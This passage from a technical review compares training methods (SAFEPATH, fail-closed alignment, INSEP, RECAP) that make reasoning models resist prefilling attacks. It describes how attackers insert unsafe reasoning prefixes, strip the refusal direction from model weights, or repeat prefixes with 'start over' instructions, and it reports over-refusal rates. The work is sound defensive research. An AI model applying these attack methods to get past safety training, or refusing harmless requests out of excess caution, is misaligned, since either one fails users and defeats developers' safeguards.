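Among these attacks, the training gave the Qwen model the smallest relative gain against a reasoning prefix. This makes sense because the training raises the probability of the sentence at the start of the reasoning, where the attacker has already placed the prefix. The model then has to produce the sentence after y_pre, which it was not trained to do. Training on plain refusals did worse still, raising the same attack's success rate from 26.2% to 32.2% on the Qwen model and from 18.1% to 25.7% on the Llama model.

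The trained Llama model sometimes returns to the sentence later in its reasoning. On average, it wrote the sentence 1.7 times per request on StrongREJECT, more than 8 times under PAIR and 0.22 times on MATH500. These later repetitions may explain why the training helps at all against a prefix. But the counts don't show that repeating the sentence changes the outcome, and PAIR still succeeded on about a quarter of the requests.

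*SAFEPATH* claims to preserve reasoning, and the Qwen model's results fit that claim fairly well. But the Llama model lost 6.4 points on MATH500 and scored slightly below the two methods that supervise whole answers, which scored 86.6% and 86.2%. The main results also include no test of over-refusal, which rose in every model tested in 2026 when this opening was used without training.

### How many examples should carry an opening

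Developers usually delete stock opening sentences from training data. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, put such sentences back into 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples and trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models on each version. They drew the sentences from five templates that introduce a revised, well-reasoned response. The safety data had 1,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two sets of harmful requests.

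| Model and test | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak | 60.0 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 8B, StrongREJECT | 36.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 60.4 | 61.2 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 7B, StrongREJECT | 23.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 40.0 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, StrongREJECT | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

For the two larger models, the best share was 50% in three rows and 100% in the other. The smallest model didn't benefit. With about 200 requests per test, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and each column comes from a single training run. In every row, the larger models scored higher with 50% or 100% than with none, so there may be a small real gain, but the data aren't enough to establish which share is best.

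The sentences affected other skills differently. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Llama model's score rose steadily from 65.7% without the sentences to 72.3% when every example had one, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored highest when 25% of examples had one. On MATH500, the sentences lowered the Llama model's score. The Qwen model's score fell from 45.0% to 37.5% on one programming test, and the Llama model's fell from 56.5% to 47.5% on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

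Tomar and colleagues suggest that the sentences work because their tokens are hard to predict and so cause large changes to the model. In the mathematics data, the word "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.6, compared with 2.07 for all tokens. A loss of 12.6 corresponds to a probability of about one in 300,000. Such a low probability is strange for a word in one of five sentences that the model was supposedly trained on hundreds of times.

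The formula for the training data may explain it. The formula attaches the sentence to the request, although the discussion treats the sentence as the opening of the response. If the formula is right, the model received these sentences only as input and didn't learn to write them, so their high loss would not have changed the model. The experiment would then have tested prompts rather than safe openings.

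### Protection without prefix examples

Training may make a model more resistant to prefixes even if the training data contains no prefixes. Coalson and Hong build on the finding that many models refuse largely through one direction in their internal state. Removing the part of the state that lies along this direction stops most refusals. Their method, fail-closed alignment, is meant to give the model several independent ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when one fails.

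Training runs for ten rounds. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. It then removes all the directions found so far from the model's state on harmful requests,

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where h is here the internal state and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The model has to learn to refuse from what is left. On harmless requests nothing is removed, and a separate loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

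Fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of answer prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, even though it included no training on prefixes. This may be because it gives the model practice at refusing without its usual refusal signal, which Yang, Zhao and Li found fades over the course of a prefix.

The average success rate conceals large differences between models. Attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, which alone accounts for about four fifths of the remaining average. Llama3-8B was also the safest of the five models against prompt attacks, with an average success rate of 0.5%, so a developer who tested only prompts would have thought it the best protected. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need explicit training on prefixes. They tested no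 reasoning models.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, do include such training, though their main target is again the refusal direction. An attacker who has the weights can estimate that direction by comparing the model's states on harmful and harmless requests, and then edit it out. INSEP makes the two sets of states harder to tell apart along the direction. One further term in its loss concerns prefixes:

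L_prefix = −log P(r | x, p),

where p is a short agreeing opening and r is the refusal that the original model gave to x. A new p is drawn at every step from a pool of 86. The openings in the test come from a separate set, so a model can't pass by memorising the ones it trained on.

Before training, a classifier scored the harm in Qwen2.5-7B's answers after a prefix at 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.022 with the full method and 0.062 without the prefix term, so that term accounts for about half of the improvement. It raised over-refusal by less than one percentage point. Removing the term that makes the states harder to tell apart lowered the score from 0.022 to 0.010, so the protection against prefixes doesn't come from INSEP's main idea.

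Keeping the two sets of openings apart is good practice, but it tests new wording more than new kinds of prefix. Both sets contain short expressions of agreement, not the long stretches of plausible reasoning that a reasoning model would have to recover from.

### What fixed demonstrations leave untaught

In all the recovery data described here, the bad opening follows a harmful request, and the right response is to turn away from harm. No example gives a harmless request an over-cautious opening and then shows the model helping. A model can therefore do well in training by refusing whenever the subject seems dangerous, without judging whether the opening was mistaken. We would expect the fall from 98% to 26% in Llama3-8B's answers to XSTest if the model had learned this shortcut, but the fall doesn't prove that it did.

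The bad openings also come from existing datasets or fixed pools, so they may not resemble what the model would write when its own reasoning goes wrong, and they don't change as the model changes during training. Struppek and colleagues found that imitations of a model's own reasoning were much more effective than general-purpose prefixes, so a fixed set may leave out the most dangerous cases.

Demonstrations have a further problem for reasoning models, because there are many good ways to recover from a flawed opening. A model might notice the likely harm, reconsider what the user wants, or answer only the safe part of the question. A supervised loss pushes the model toward the wording of the one recovery in the example, even if it would have reached an equally good answer by another route. *SAFEPATH* avoids this by leaving the later reasoning out of the loss, but then its safety training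 doesn't depend on whether that reasoning ends well.

Qi and colleagues mention in a footnote that their examples relate to exploration, meaning the range of outputs a model tries during reinforcement learning. They leave that connection to later work.

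## Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning prefixes

With reinforcement learning, a developer can supply a flawed opening to the chain of thought and let the model work out how to recover. Peng and colleagues used this idea in RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), a method for training reasoning models. RECAP starts some chains of thought with a flawed, or "counter-aligned", prefix, lets the model continue, and rewards only the final answer, so the model can word its recovery in any way that leads to a good answer. Some of the prefixes contain over-cautious reasoning about harmless requests, so refusing isn't always the right recovery.

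### The requests and their prefixes

Peng and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B, on 5,000 requests.

| Requests | Number | Source | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | BeaverTails | Unsafe reasoning on about half |
| Harmless but easily refused | 1,000 | STAR-1 | Over-cautious reasoning on about half |
| Mathematics problems | 3,000 | GSM8K and MATH | None |

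About one request in five therefore had a prefix. Each prefix was 500 words long, or perhaps 670 tokens. By comparison, after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, DSQwen-14B wrote an average of 222 tokens of reasoning on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

The unsafe prefixes came from DSQwen-7B, one of the less safe models in the swap experiments. It generated five chains of thought for each harmful request. Peng and colleagues chose one that a classifier labeled unsafe or, if there were none, the one that looked least safe, and cut it to 500 words. They seem to have run the classifier before making the cut, so some prefixes may end before the reasoning turns harmful. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on reset tokens by checking the part they kept.

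To make the over-cautious prefixes, Peng and colleagues trained DSQwen-7B further on safety examples until it often reasoned toward refusal even on harmless requests. They then ran it on the harmless training requests and kept the start of its reasoning as the prefixes. They describe no similar screening of these prefixes.

Both kinds of prefix were fixed before reinforcement learning began, so RECAP's prefixes may still differ from the model's own mistakes. But they are long passages of real reasoning from a related model, which makes them closer to those mistakes than a short phrase of agreement would be.

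### Why the mixture matters

A model can earn rewards through shortcuts that don't involve judging the request. The table shows what four simple strategies would earn if the openings the model writes itself already lead toward a good answer. A good answer earns 1 and a bad one earns 0.

| Strategy | Harmful, unsafe prefix | Harmful, no prefix | Harmless, over-cautious prefix | Harmless, no prefix |
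|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse if the opening looks foreign, otherwise judge the request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of what the opening suggests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge the request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that refuses everything fails on the harmless requests, whether or not they have prefixes. But if only harmful requests had prefixes, a model could earn full reward by refusing whenever the start of its reasoning looked like something it hadn't written. Adding over-cautious prefixes to harmless requests makes that strategy fail. Some requests also need to have no prefix, because a model could handle all the prefixed ones correctly by always doing the opposite of what the prefix suggests.

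In their ablations, Peng and colleagues prefilled only harmful requests, and the trained models still answered most XSTest questions. This suggests that including harmless requests in training does much to prevent over-refusal, even without prefixes. However, XSTest contains no prefixes, so it couldn't show whether a model had learned to refuse after any prefix it didn't write.

### Sampling and scoring a group

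Suppose the next training request asks how to stop a Python process, and its prefix contains reasoning that leads toward a refusal because the request sounds dangerous. The current model continues from this prefix 16 times, each time finishing the chain of thought and giving an answer. These 16 rollouts form a group. The request, reasoning and answer can total at most 8,000 tokens.

A separate scorer then gives each rollout a reward R_i, where i runs from 1 to 16. The scorer depends on the kind of request:

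- For harmful requests, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B rates how safe the answer is.
- For harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 if it is unclear whether the model complied, and 1 if the model complied.
- For mathematics, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

For safety, Peng and colleagues use the classifier's raw numerical output instead of its yes-or-no label. An answer that is clearly safe can then earn more than a borderline one, so training can still compare rollouts that would all get the same label. (They also tested RECAP with the labels as a simple pass-or-fail reward.)

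RECAP's alignment rewards depend on the request and the final answer, so the model isn't penalized for harmful text in its chain of thought if the answer is safe. Many successful attacks in the FAR.AI tests produced harmful reasoning with a safe answer. RECAP may still reduce such reasoning indirectly, since a model that abandons it early is probably more likely to answer safely.

### From rewards to advantages

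Training compares each rollout with the others in its group. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than the group's average, and training makes its tokens more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely.

In a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If four of the 16 rollouts on the Python question help and the other 12 refuse, the advantages are the same, because they depend only on the share that succeed.

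With k successes out of G rollouts, each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). If only one of 16 rollouts recovers, it gets +3.87 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. This suits RECAP because recoveries may be rare at first, and rare successes are weighted heavily.

This way of computing advantages comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward that the model can expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from the basic theory of reinforcement learning and shows that subtracting an expected reward makes the updates less noisy without changing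 their average direction. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, pushing all sampled tokens up by the same amount has no effect on average, and subtracting a constant removes only that push.

Mishra and colleagues also stress a weakness of the method. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. Suppose a model responding to a harmful request continues the unsafe reasoning for 300 tokens, then changes course and refuses. If that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, training reinforces those 300 tokens as strongly as the sentence where the model changed course.

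Comparing rollouts corrects part of this. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that when several rollouts begin with the same words, GRPO in effect scores those words by their average reward across those rollouts. Suppose the success and one failure in the group of four both start by questioning the prefix in the same words. The two advantages average about +0.58, so training still favours that start. With 16 rollouts per request, such overlaps are probably common just after the prefix and rare a few sentences later.

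### The objective

RECAP uses DAPO, a modified version of GRPO that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described in *DAPO* (2025). Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t min( ρ_i,t A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_i ) ].

The symbols mean the following:

- E is an average over training requests and the groups sampled for them.
- o_i is rollout i, including any prefix, and |o_i| is its length in tokens. The outer sum runs over the G = 16 rollouts in the group.
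- The inner sum runs over token positions t from t_0 to |o_i|. Without a prefix, t_0 = 1. With a prefix of L tokens, t_0 = L + 1, so the sum begins at the first token that the model wrote itself.
- N is the number of tokens that these two sums cover.
- ρ_i,t is the probability that the model with its current parameters θ gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it had under the model that generated the rollout.
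- A_i is the advantage.
- clip(ρ, a, b) replaces ρ with a if it is below a and with b if it is above b. Peng and colleagues set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.28.

At the first update after sampling, the current model is the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio ρ_i,t is 1 and clipping has no effect. But sampling is slow, so developers usually make several updates with each batch of rollouts. *DAPO* describes making 16 updates per batch. After the first update, the ratios drift away from 1, and clipping limits how much one batch can change the model.

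If A_i is positive and the token's probability has risen by more than 28%, the clipped term is the smaller one, and because it is constant, the token contributes no gradient. If A_i is negative, the same happens once the probability has fallen by more than 20%. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction keeps its full gradient.

GRPO normally uses 0.2 for both limits. *DAPO* argues that this holds back unlikely tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The wider upper limit is also useful for recovery, since the words that begin a correction may be very unlikely after 500 words of flawed reasoning. If such a word starts at 0.01 and rises by the full amount with every batch, it takes 16 batches to pass 0.5 with the wider limit and 22 with the narrower one. RECAP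 goes through its data only once, so these repeated increases would have to come from training on similar requests.

GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts, so a token in a long rollout counts for less. DAPO instead gives every token in the group the same weight. It also drops the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and RECAP's objective omits it too. Without this penalty, the 3,000 mathematics problems presumably help to preserve ordinary reasoning.

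### Groups that teach nothing

Now suppose the prefix on the Python question is aligned and already contains reasoning that leads toward helping. All 16 rollouts then help, and each gets a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so there is nothing to reinforce. The advantage formula gives 0/0, which software usually treats as zero. The same happens if a prefix is so strong that all 16 rollouts fail.

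DAPO discards such groups and samples more requests until the batch is full. *DAPO* reports that adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. However, the changes were added one after another, and the gain from each might have been different in another order.

RECAP keeps a group only if

- fewer than G of its rollouts have R_i = 0, and
- fewer than G have R_i > τ, where τ is a threshold for a good answer.

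The threshold is needed because the safety rewards are continuous. Four answers with rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 are about equally safe, but dividing by the rewards' small standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 would give the same advantages. Without the threshold, the model would learn as much from trivial differences in the classifier's scores as from the difference between a safe and a harmful answer.

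If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 independent rollouts with pass-or-fail rewards contains both successes and failures is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that the group has both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 81.5% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 14.9% |

A model that already answers safely 99.9% of the time would learn from only about one harmful request in 60. If a counter-aligned prefix lowered its rate of safe answers to 90%, it would learn from about four in five. An aligned prefix would push the rate even closer to 100%, so the model would learn from even fewer requests. This fits the poor results Peng and colleagues got from training with safe prefixes.

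By the same reasoning, good prefixes should help where a model nearly always fails. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prefills parts of correct solutions to mathematics problems that the model almost never solves unaided. These prefixes raise the success rate from near zero, while RECAP's lower it from near 100%. Both changes make a mix of successful and failed rollouts more likely.

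### What masking does in reinforcement learning

RECAP's objective masks the prefix, as supervised recovery training does. In the simplest case, masking makes almost no difference in RECAP, although it is important in supervised training. The argument below is inferred from RECAP's objective. Peng and colleagues do not derive this result, and no experiment has tested it.

Suppose that the sum did include the prefix. Write g_t for the change in the parameters that would make prefix token t more likely. All 16 rollouts share the same request and the same prefix, so g_t is the same in each of them. At the first update, when every ratio is 1, the prefix token contributes

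(1/N) Σ_i A_i g_t = (g_t/N) Σ_i A_i = 0,

because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. On the Python question, four rollouts push the prefix up by 1.73 each and twelve push it down by 0.58 each, and the pushes cancel exactly. The comparison of shared openings leads to the same conclusion. Every rollout begins with the prefix, so its average reward is the group's average, and it is neither better nor worse than that.

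Masking would still change N. If the model writes 500 tokens after a prefix of 670, counting the prefix would cut the weight of each generated token to 43% of its weight without the prefix in the count. Requests with prefixes would then influence training less than requests without them, which would partly defeat the purpose of including them.

The cancellation also depends on conditions that real training often breaks, such as equal weighting of tokens. GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so the net update to the prefix is proportional to Σ A_i/|o_i|, which is usually not zero. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose the successful rollout has 1,000 tokens and the failures have 2,000 each. The sum is 1.73/1,000 − 3 × 0.58/2,000, or about +0.0009, so training would make the flawed prefix more likely. If the successful rollout were the longer one, training would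 make the prefix less likely.

Without masking, GRPO could make a model less careful in how it starts. On harmful requests, the successful rollouts are mostly refusals, which tend to be shorter than detailed harmful answers, so GRPO would tend to make unsafe openings more likely. On harmless requests, the failures are the refusals, so it would make over-cautious openings less likely. Peng and colleagues also ran RECAP with GRPO, and masking makes a difference in those runs.

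Clipping can also break the cancellation, but only in later updates. As in supervised training, prefix tokens can become more or less likely even if nothing trains them directly. While a prefix token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.28, all 16 terms are multiplied by the same ratio and still cancel. Above 1.28, the terms with positive advantages stop contributing to the gradient while the negative ones continue, so the update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, the update raises it. Both effects move the token back toward its earlier probability, so clipping is probably less of a problem than unequal weighting.

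Leaving out part of a group has a less predictable effect. *DAPO* found that training was more stable when rollouts cut off at the length limit were left out of the loss. If one of the three failures in the group of four were dropped this way after the advantages were calculated, the remaining advantages would sum to +0.58 and make the prefix more likely. Splitting a group between two updates would cause a similar imbalance in each. If every rollout had its own prefix, the advantages would not cancel on any prefix, and training would reinforce whichever prefixes happened to come before successful answers.

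Setlur and colleagues also always mask their prefixes, because text from another source can be very unlikely under the current model, and training directly on such tokens tends to be unstable. For example, if a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, it has hardly changed, but the ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, which is far outside the clipping limits. Masking avoids this problem whether or not the terms would cancel in theory.

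A prefix masked from the loss still affects what the model learns. *Prefix Grouper* (2025), which describes a way to save computation when rollouts share a long input, shows that the GRPO loss depends only on the response tokens but that gradients still pass through attention to the shared input. The model is therefore trained to use the flawed reasoning when it writes what comes next, but not directly to predict that reasoning.

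## What the reinforcement learning method achieved and where the evidence stops

Peng and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same 5,000 requests, one with RECAP and one with ordinary DAPO, which uses no prefixes. Any difference between the versions should therefore come from the flawed prefixes. In the table, "Start" is the model before this training. The first four rows give the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests, and the last two give the percentage of helpful answers to harmless ones. The flawed prefixes in the second row come from DSQwen-1.5B. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain jailbreak prompts, which the models received without a prefix.

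| Test | Llama 8B, start | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen 14B, start | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT, flawed prefix | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
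| Fortress, harmless requests | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |

With a flawed prefix, unsafe answers fell from about 21% to 1.3% in the smaller model and from about 19% to 2% in the larger one. This test closely resembles RECAP's training, so a large gain is not surprising. The jailbreak results are more interesting because those prompts contain no prefix, yet RECAP still more than halved the unsafe answers on WildJailbreak in both models. In the larger model, RECAP and DAPO tied on plain StrongREJECT and XSTest. DAPO had left only three unsafe answers out of 313 on StrongREJECT, so there was little to improve.

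Peng and colleagues summarise these results as average gains of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% in helpfulness. These are relative changes, like their averages for the swap experiments. In percentage points, the gains are about 10, 15 and 6.

### How firm the gains are

RECAP scored 91.87 for helpfulness on XSTest, compared with 78.00 for DAPO, but DAPO's score was unusually low. DSLlama-8B scored 90.40 before this training, so RECAP mostly avoided a loss that DAPO caused. DAPO caused little or no loss in other runs, scoring 89.20 with a pass-or-fail safety reward, where RECAP scored 95.20, and 90.40 when the training data had no mathematics. RECAP seems to avoid over-refusal fairly reliably, but its advantage over DAPO on this test ranges from nothing to about 14 points.

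Replacing the pass-or-fail reward with the classifier's numerical output raised RECAP's WildJailbreak score from 82.15 to 88.75 but lowered its XSTest score from 95.20 to 91.87. The same change did not improve DAPO's WildJailbreak score (72.85 and 72.90) and lowered its XSTest score by 11 points. RECAP also works with GRPO, raising its WildJailbreak score from 71.30 to 86.75 and its XSTest score from 80.00 to 92.00.

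DAPO is a weak baseline on Fortress, a set of 500 prompts written by experts for Scale AI. Supervised training on STAR-1, an existing safety dataset, scored 78.49 with the smaller model and 79.05 with the larger one, both about 10 points above DAPO. RECAP's lead over STAR-1 on the larger model is about one point, which could easily be chance. But STAR-1 lowered that model's XSTest score to 86.40, and RECAP beat STAR-1 by 13 and 17 points on WildJailbreak.

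DAPO led RECAP on WildJailbreak early in training, but RECAP overtook it as DAPO's progress slowed. This fits the earlier calculation that a model learns little from requests it already handles safely nearly every time. But it also suggests that flawed prefixes might help with jailbreaks mainly by making the training requests harder. Training DAPO on disguised requests of similar difficulty would show whether practice at recovery adds anything beyond that.

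Peng and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds to check that RECAP doesn't damage mathematical ability. The table gives averages and standard deviations. On AIME 2024, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | Llama 8B, DAPO | Llama 8B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, DAPO | Qwen 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.07 ± 0.76 | 84.33 ± 0.70 | 89.07 ± 0.65 | 89.73 ± 0.30 |
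| GSM8K | 93.49 ± 0.31 | 93.50 ± 0.25 | 97.24 ± 0.25 | 97.88 ± 0.12 |
| AIME 2024 | 64.45 ± 3.85 | 72.22 ± 1.92 | 85.56 ± 1.92 | 85.56 ± 1.92 |

RECAP never scores lower in mathematics, but most of its gains are about the size of the variation between seeds. The 8-point difference on AIME is just over two problems out of 30. Peng and colleagues do not claim that RECAP caused these gains, and the safest reading is that it does not harm mathematical performance.

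They also describe the number of tokens the models write as comparable. This is true on most tests, but on plain StrongREJECT the larger model's average output grew from 371 to 554 tokens, mostly because its final answers became almost twice as long.

### Comparison with the reset token

Peng and colleagues also compared RECAP with Backtracking on DSLlama-8B, and RECAP did better on every test. In Backtracking, a method by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, the model uses a reset token to withdraw its text and start again. Backtracking scored 84.44 on StrongREJECT, 67.51 with a flawed prefix, 74.00 on WildJailbreak, 78.52 on Fortress and 75.00 on XSTest.

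RECAP and Backtracking differ in their training algorithms as well as in how the model recovers. RECAP uses reinforcement learning, while Backtracking uses supervised training and preference optimisation. Ordinary DAPO, which teaches no recovery, beat Backtracking by about 12 points on StrongREJECT both with and without a prefix, so much of RECAP's lead on that test may come from reinforcement learning. The reset token may well still be useful, because Backtracking scored 2 to 11 points higher than plain supervised training on all four safety tests. A fair test of the two kinds of recovery would train both with the same algorithm.

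### Share, length and source of the prefixes

Peng and colleagues then varied the prefixes, using DSLlama-8B and only the 2,000 requests that concern safety or over-refusal. They added prefixes only to harmful requests. The last three rows of the table use harmful requests from STAR-1, so they have their own baseline.

| Training | StrongREJECT, flawed prefix | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest |
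|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefixes | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 |
| 25% of harmful requests prefixed | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 |
| 100-word prefixes | 92.97 | 73.85 | 79.77 | 92.40 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 82.44 | 92.00 |
| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 82.99 | 91.20 |
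| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.45 | 86.80 |
| STAR-1, no prefixes | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 | 92.00 |
| STAR-1, unsafe prefixes | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 | 91.55 |
| STAR-1, safe prefixes | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 | 96.60 |

Jailbreak safety falls when the share of harmful requests given a prefix rises from 75% to 100%. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that the model then never practises opening its own reasoning on a harmful request. This is sensible, but the effect is modest. Prefixing every harmful request still gave better jailbreak scores than prefixing half of them, and the same safety score on plain StrongREJECT (98.72). The clearer drawback is in helpfulness, which declines steadily from 25% onwards. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise, but a developer more worried about jailbreaks could reasonably choose 75%.

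Compared with 500-word prefixes, 700-word prefixes lowered the WildJailbreak score by 3 points and the XSTest score by more than 4. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model comes to rely too much on the inserted reasoning. But the Fortress score rose by more than 3 points, and higher safety on that test with lower helpfulness on XSTest looks more like general caution than a simple loss of safety. Alternatively, a prefix of this length, perhaps 930 tokens, may contain nearly everything a model would say about a harmful request, leaving it little to practise except the refusal itself.

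The results in these comparisons also seem to vary a lot from run to run. If both series used the default for the other setting, the 50% row and the 500-word row used the same training setup. Their scores differ by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak and 2.6 on Fortress, about the same as the gap between 75% and 100% or between 500 and 700 words. The advantage of using some unsafe prefixes over using none is much larger, but the best share and length remain uncertain.

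The difference between safe and unsafe prefixes is far too large to be noise. Training with safe prefixes left the model only moderately safer than before and much less safe than ordinary DAPO did. If every harmful request had a safe prefix, the lack of failed rollouts to learn from, described earlier, explains this well. If half the harmful requests had no prefix, as in the default setting, ordinary training on that half should have improved safety more, so some other effect must have interfered.

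The ablations and main tests don't show what the over-cautious prefixes contribute, because they use no prefixes on harmless requests. One published example, the question about killing a Python process, does show recovery on a harmless request. Running XSTest with over-cautious prefixes would be a simple way to check.

### Attackers who control more of the reasoning

Two of the stress tests give the attacker more control than writing a single opening does. In the first, the attacker writes the whole chain of thought and closes it, so the model has to go straight to its answer. DSLlama-8B gave safe answers to 70.29% of StrongREJECT requests after DAPO and 98.08% after RECAP. For DSQwen-14B, the rates were 73.48% and 96.49%. RECAP's training always left the reasoning open, so the RECAP models were handling a situation they had not been trained on.

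In the second test, the attacker inserts a flawed prefix, lets the model reason and answer, tells it to ignore all that and start over, and then inserts the prefix again.

| Times the prefix was inserted | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.23 | 98.72 |
| 2 | 70.29 | 98.08 |
| 3 | 69.65 | 97.44 |

RECAP's unsafe answers rose from 4 to 6 to 8 out of 313, and DAPO's from 65 to 93 to 95. Peng and colleagues conclude that the decline levels off. DAPO's does, but RECAP's continues at the same slow pace, so three rounds aren't enough to tell where it ends. (Both scores in the second row are identical to DSLlama-8B's scores in the first stress test. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

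Peng and colleagues call both attacks adaptive because they designed them to get around the model's self-correction, but the attacker repeats a fixed procedure and does not change the text in response to the model's behavior. Searching for the prefix that works best against a RECAP-trained model would be a harder test, especially since imitations of a model's own reasoning worked so well in the FAR.AI study. Neither attack prefills the start of the answer, which is where the 2026 tests found the highest success rates.

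The training also transfers to prefixes from another generator. RECAP used unsafe reasoning from DSQwen-7B, while the tests used reasoning from DSQwen-1.5B. Training on prefixes from DSQwen-1.5B itself gave a score of 96.81 on the prefixed test, compared with 98.70 in the main results, so the change of generator apparently did not lower the score. But both generators were trained on the same model's outputs and probably produce text in a similar style. Prefixes from a model with a different style would be a harder test of transfer.

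### Whether the model recovers by reflecting

Peng and colleagues argue that RECAP teaches models to reflect on their reasoning. They had GPT-4o judge whether each chain of thought from DSQwen-14B contained reflection, such as revising an earlier claim or explicitly recognising an unsafe statement. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of outputs contained reflection after RECAP training, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. On StrongREJECT with flawed prefixes, the figures were 83.4% and 59.7%.

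The trained model clearly writes this kind of text more often. But the measure overlaps with safety itself, because a model about to refuse will often say that the request is unsafe. Reflection would therefore increase along with refusals even if it did not contribute to them.

Many safe answers also came without any reflection. After RECAP training, 91.65% of the WildJailbreak answers were safe and 74.2% of the outputs contained reflection, so at least 17% of the outputs were safe without it. After DAPO training, at least 34% were safe without reflection. With flawed prefixes, the minimums were 15% for RECAP and 21% for DAPO.

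When reflection occurs after a prefix, it usually has to come early, because the model writes little reasoning of its own. The RECAP version of DSQwen-14B wrote an average of 203 tokens after a flawed prefix of about 270. In a published example about a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, the model continues the explanation for a few sentences, then breaks off and turns to the question of why anyone would want to build one. A model can evidently also recover without admitting an error. In the Python example, it never takes back its claim that the question is unsafe, but the alternatives it offers instead are instructions for stopping the process.

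The best evidence on whether reflection is needed comes from the stress test in which the attacker writes all the reasoning. The table compares this test with the ordinary prefixed test, in which the model can still add its own reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning left open | Reasoning closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSLlama-8B, DAPO | 79.23 | 70.29 | 8.9 |
| DSLlama-8B, RECAP | 98.70 | 98.08 | 0.6 |
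| DSQwen-14B, DAPO | 80.51 | 73.48 | 7.0 |
| DSQwen-14B, RECAP | 98.08 | 96.49 | 1.6 |

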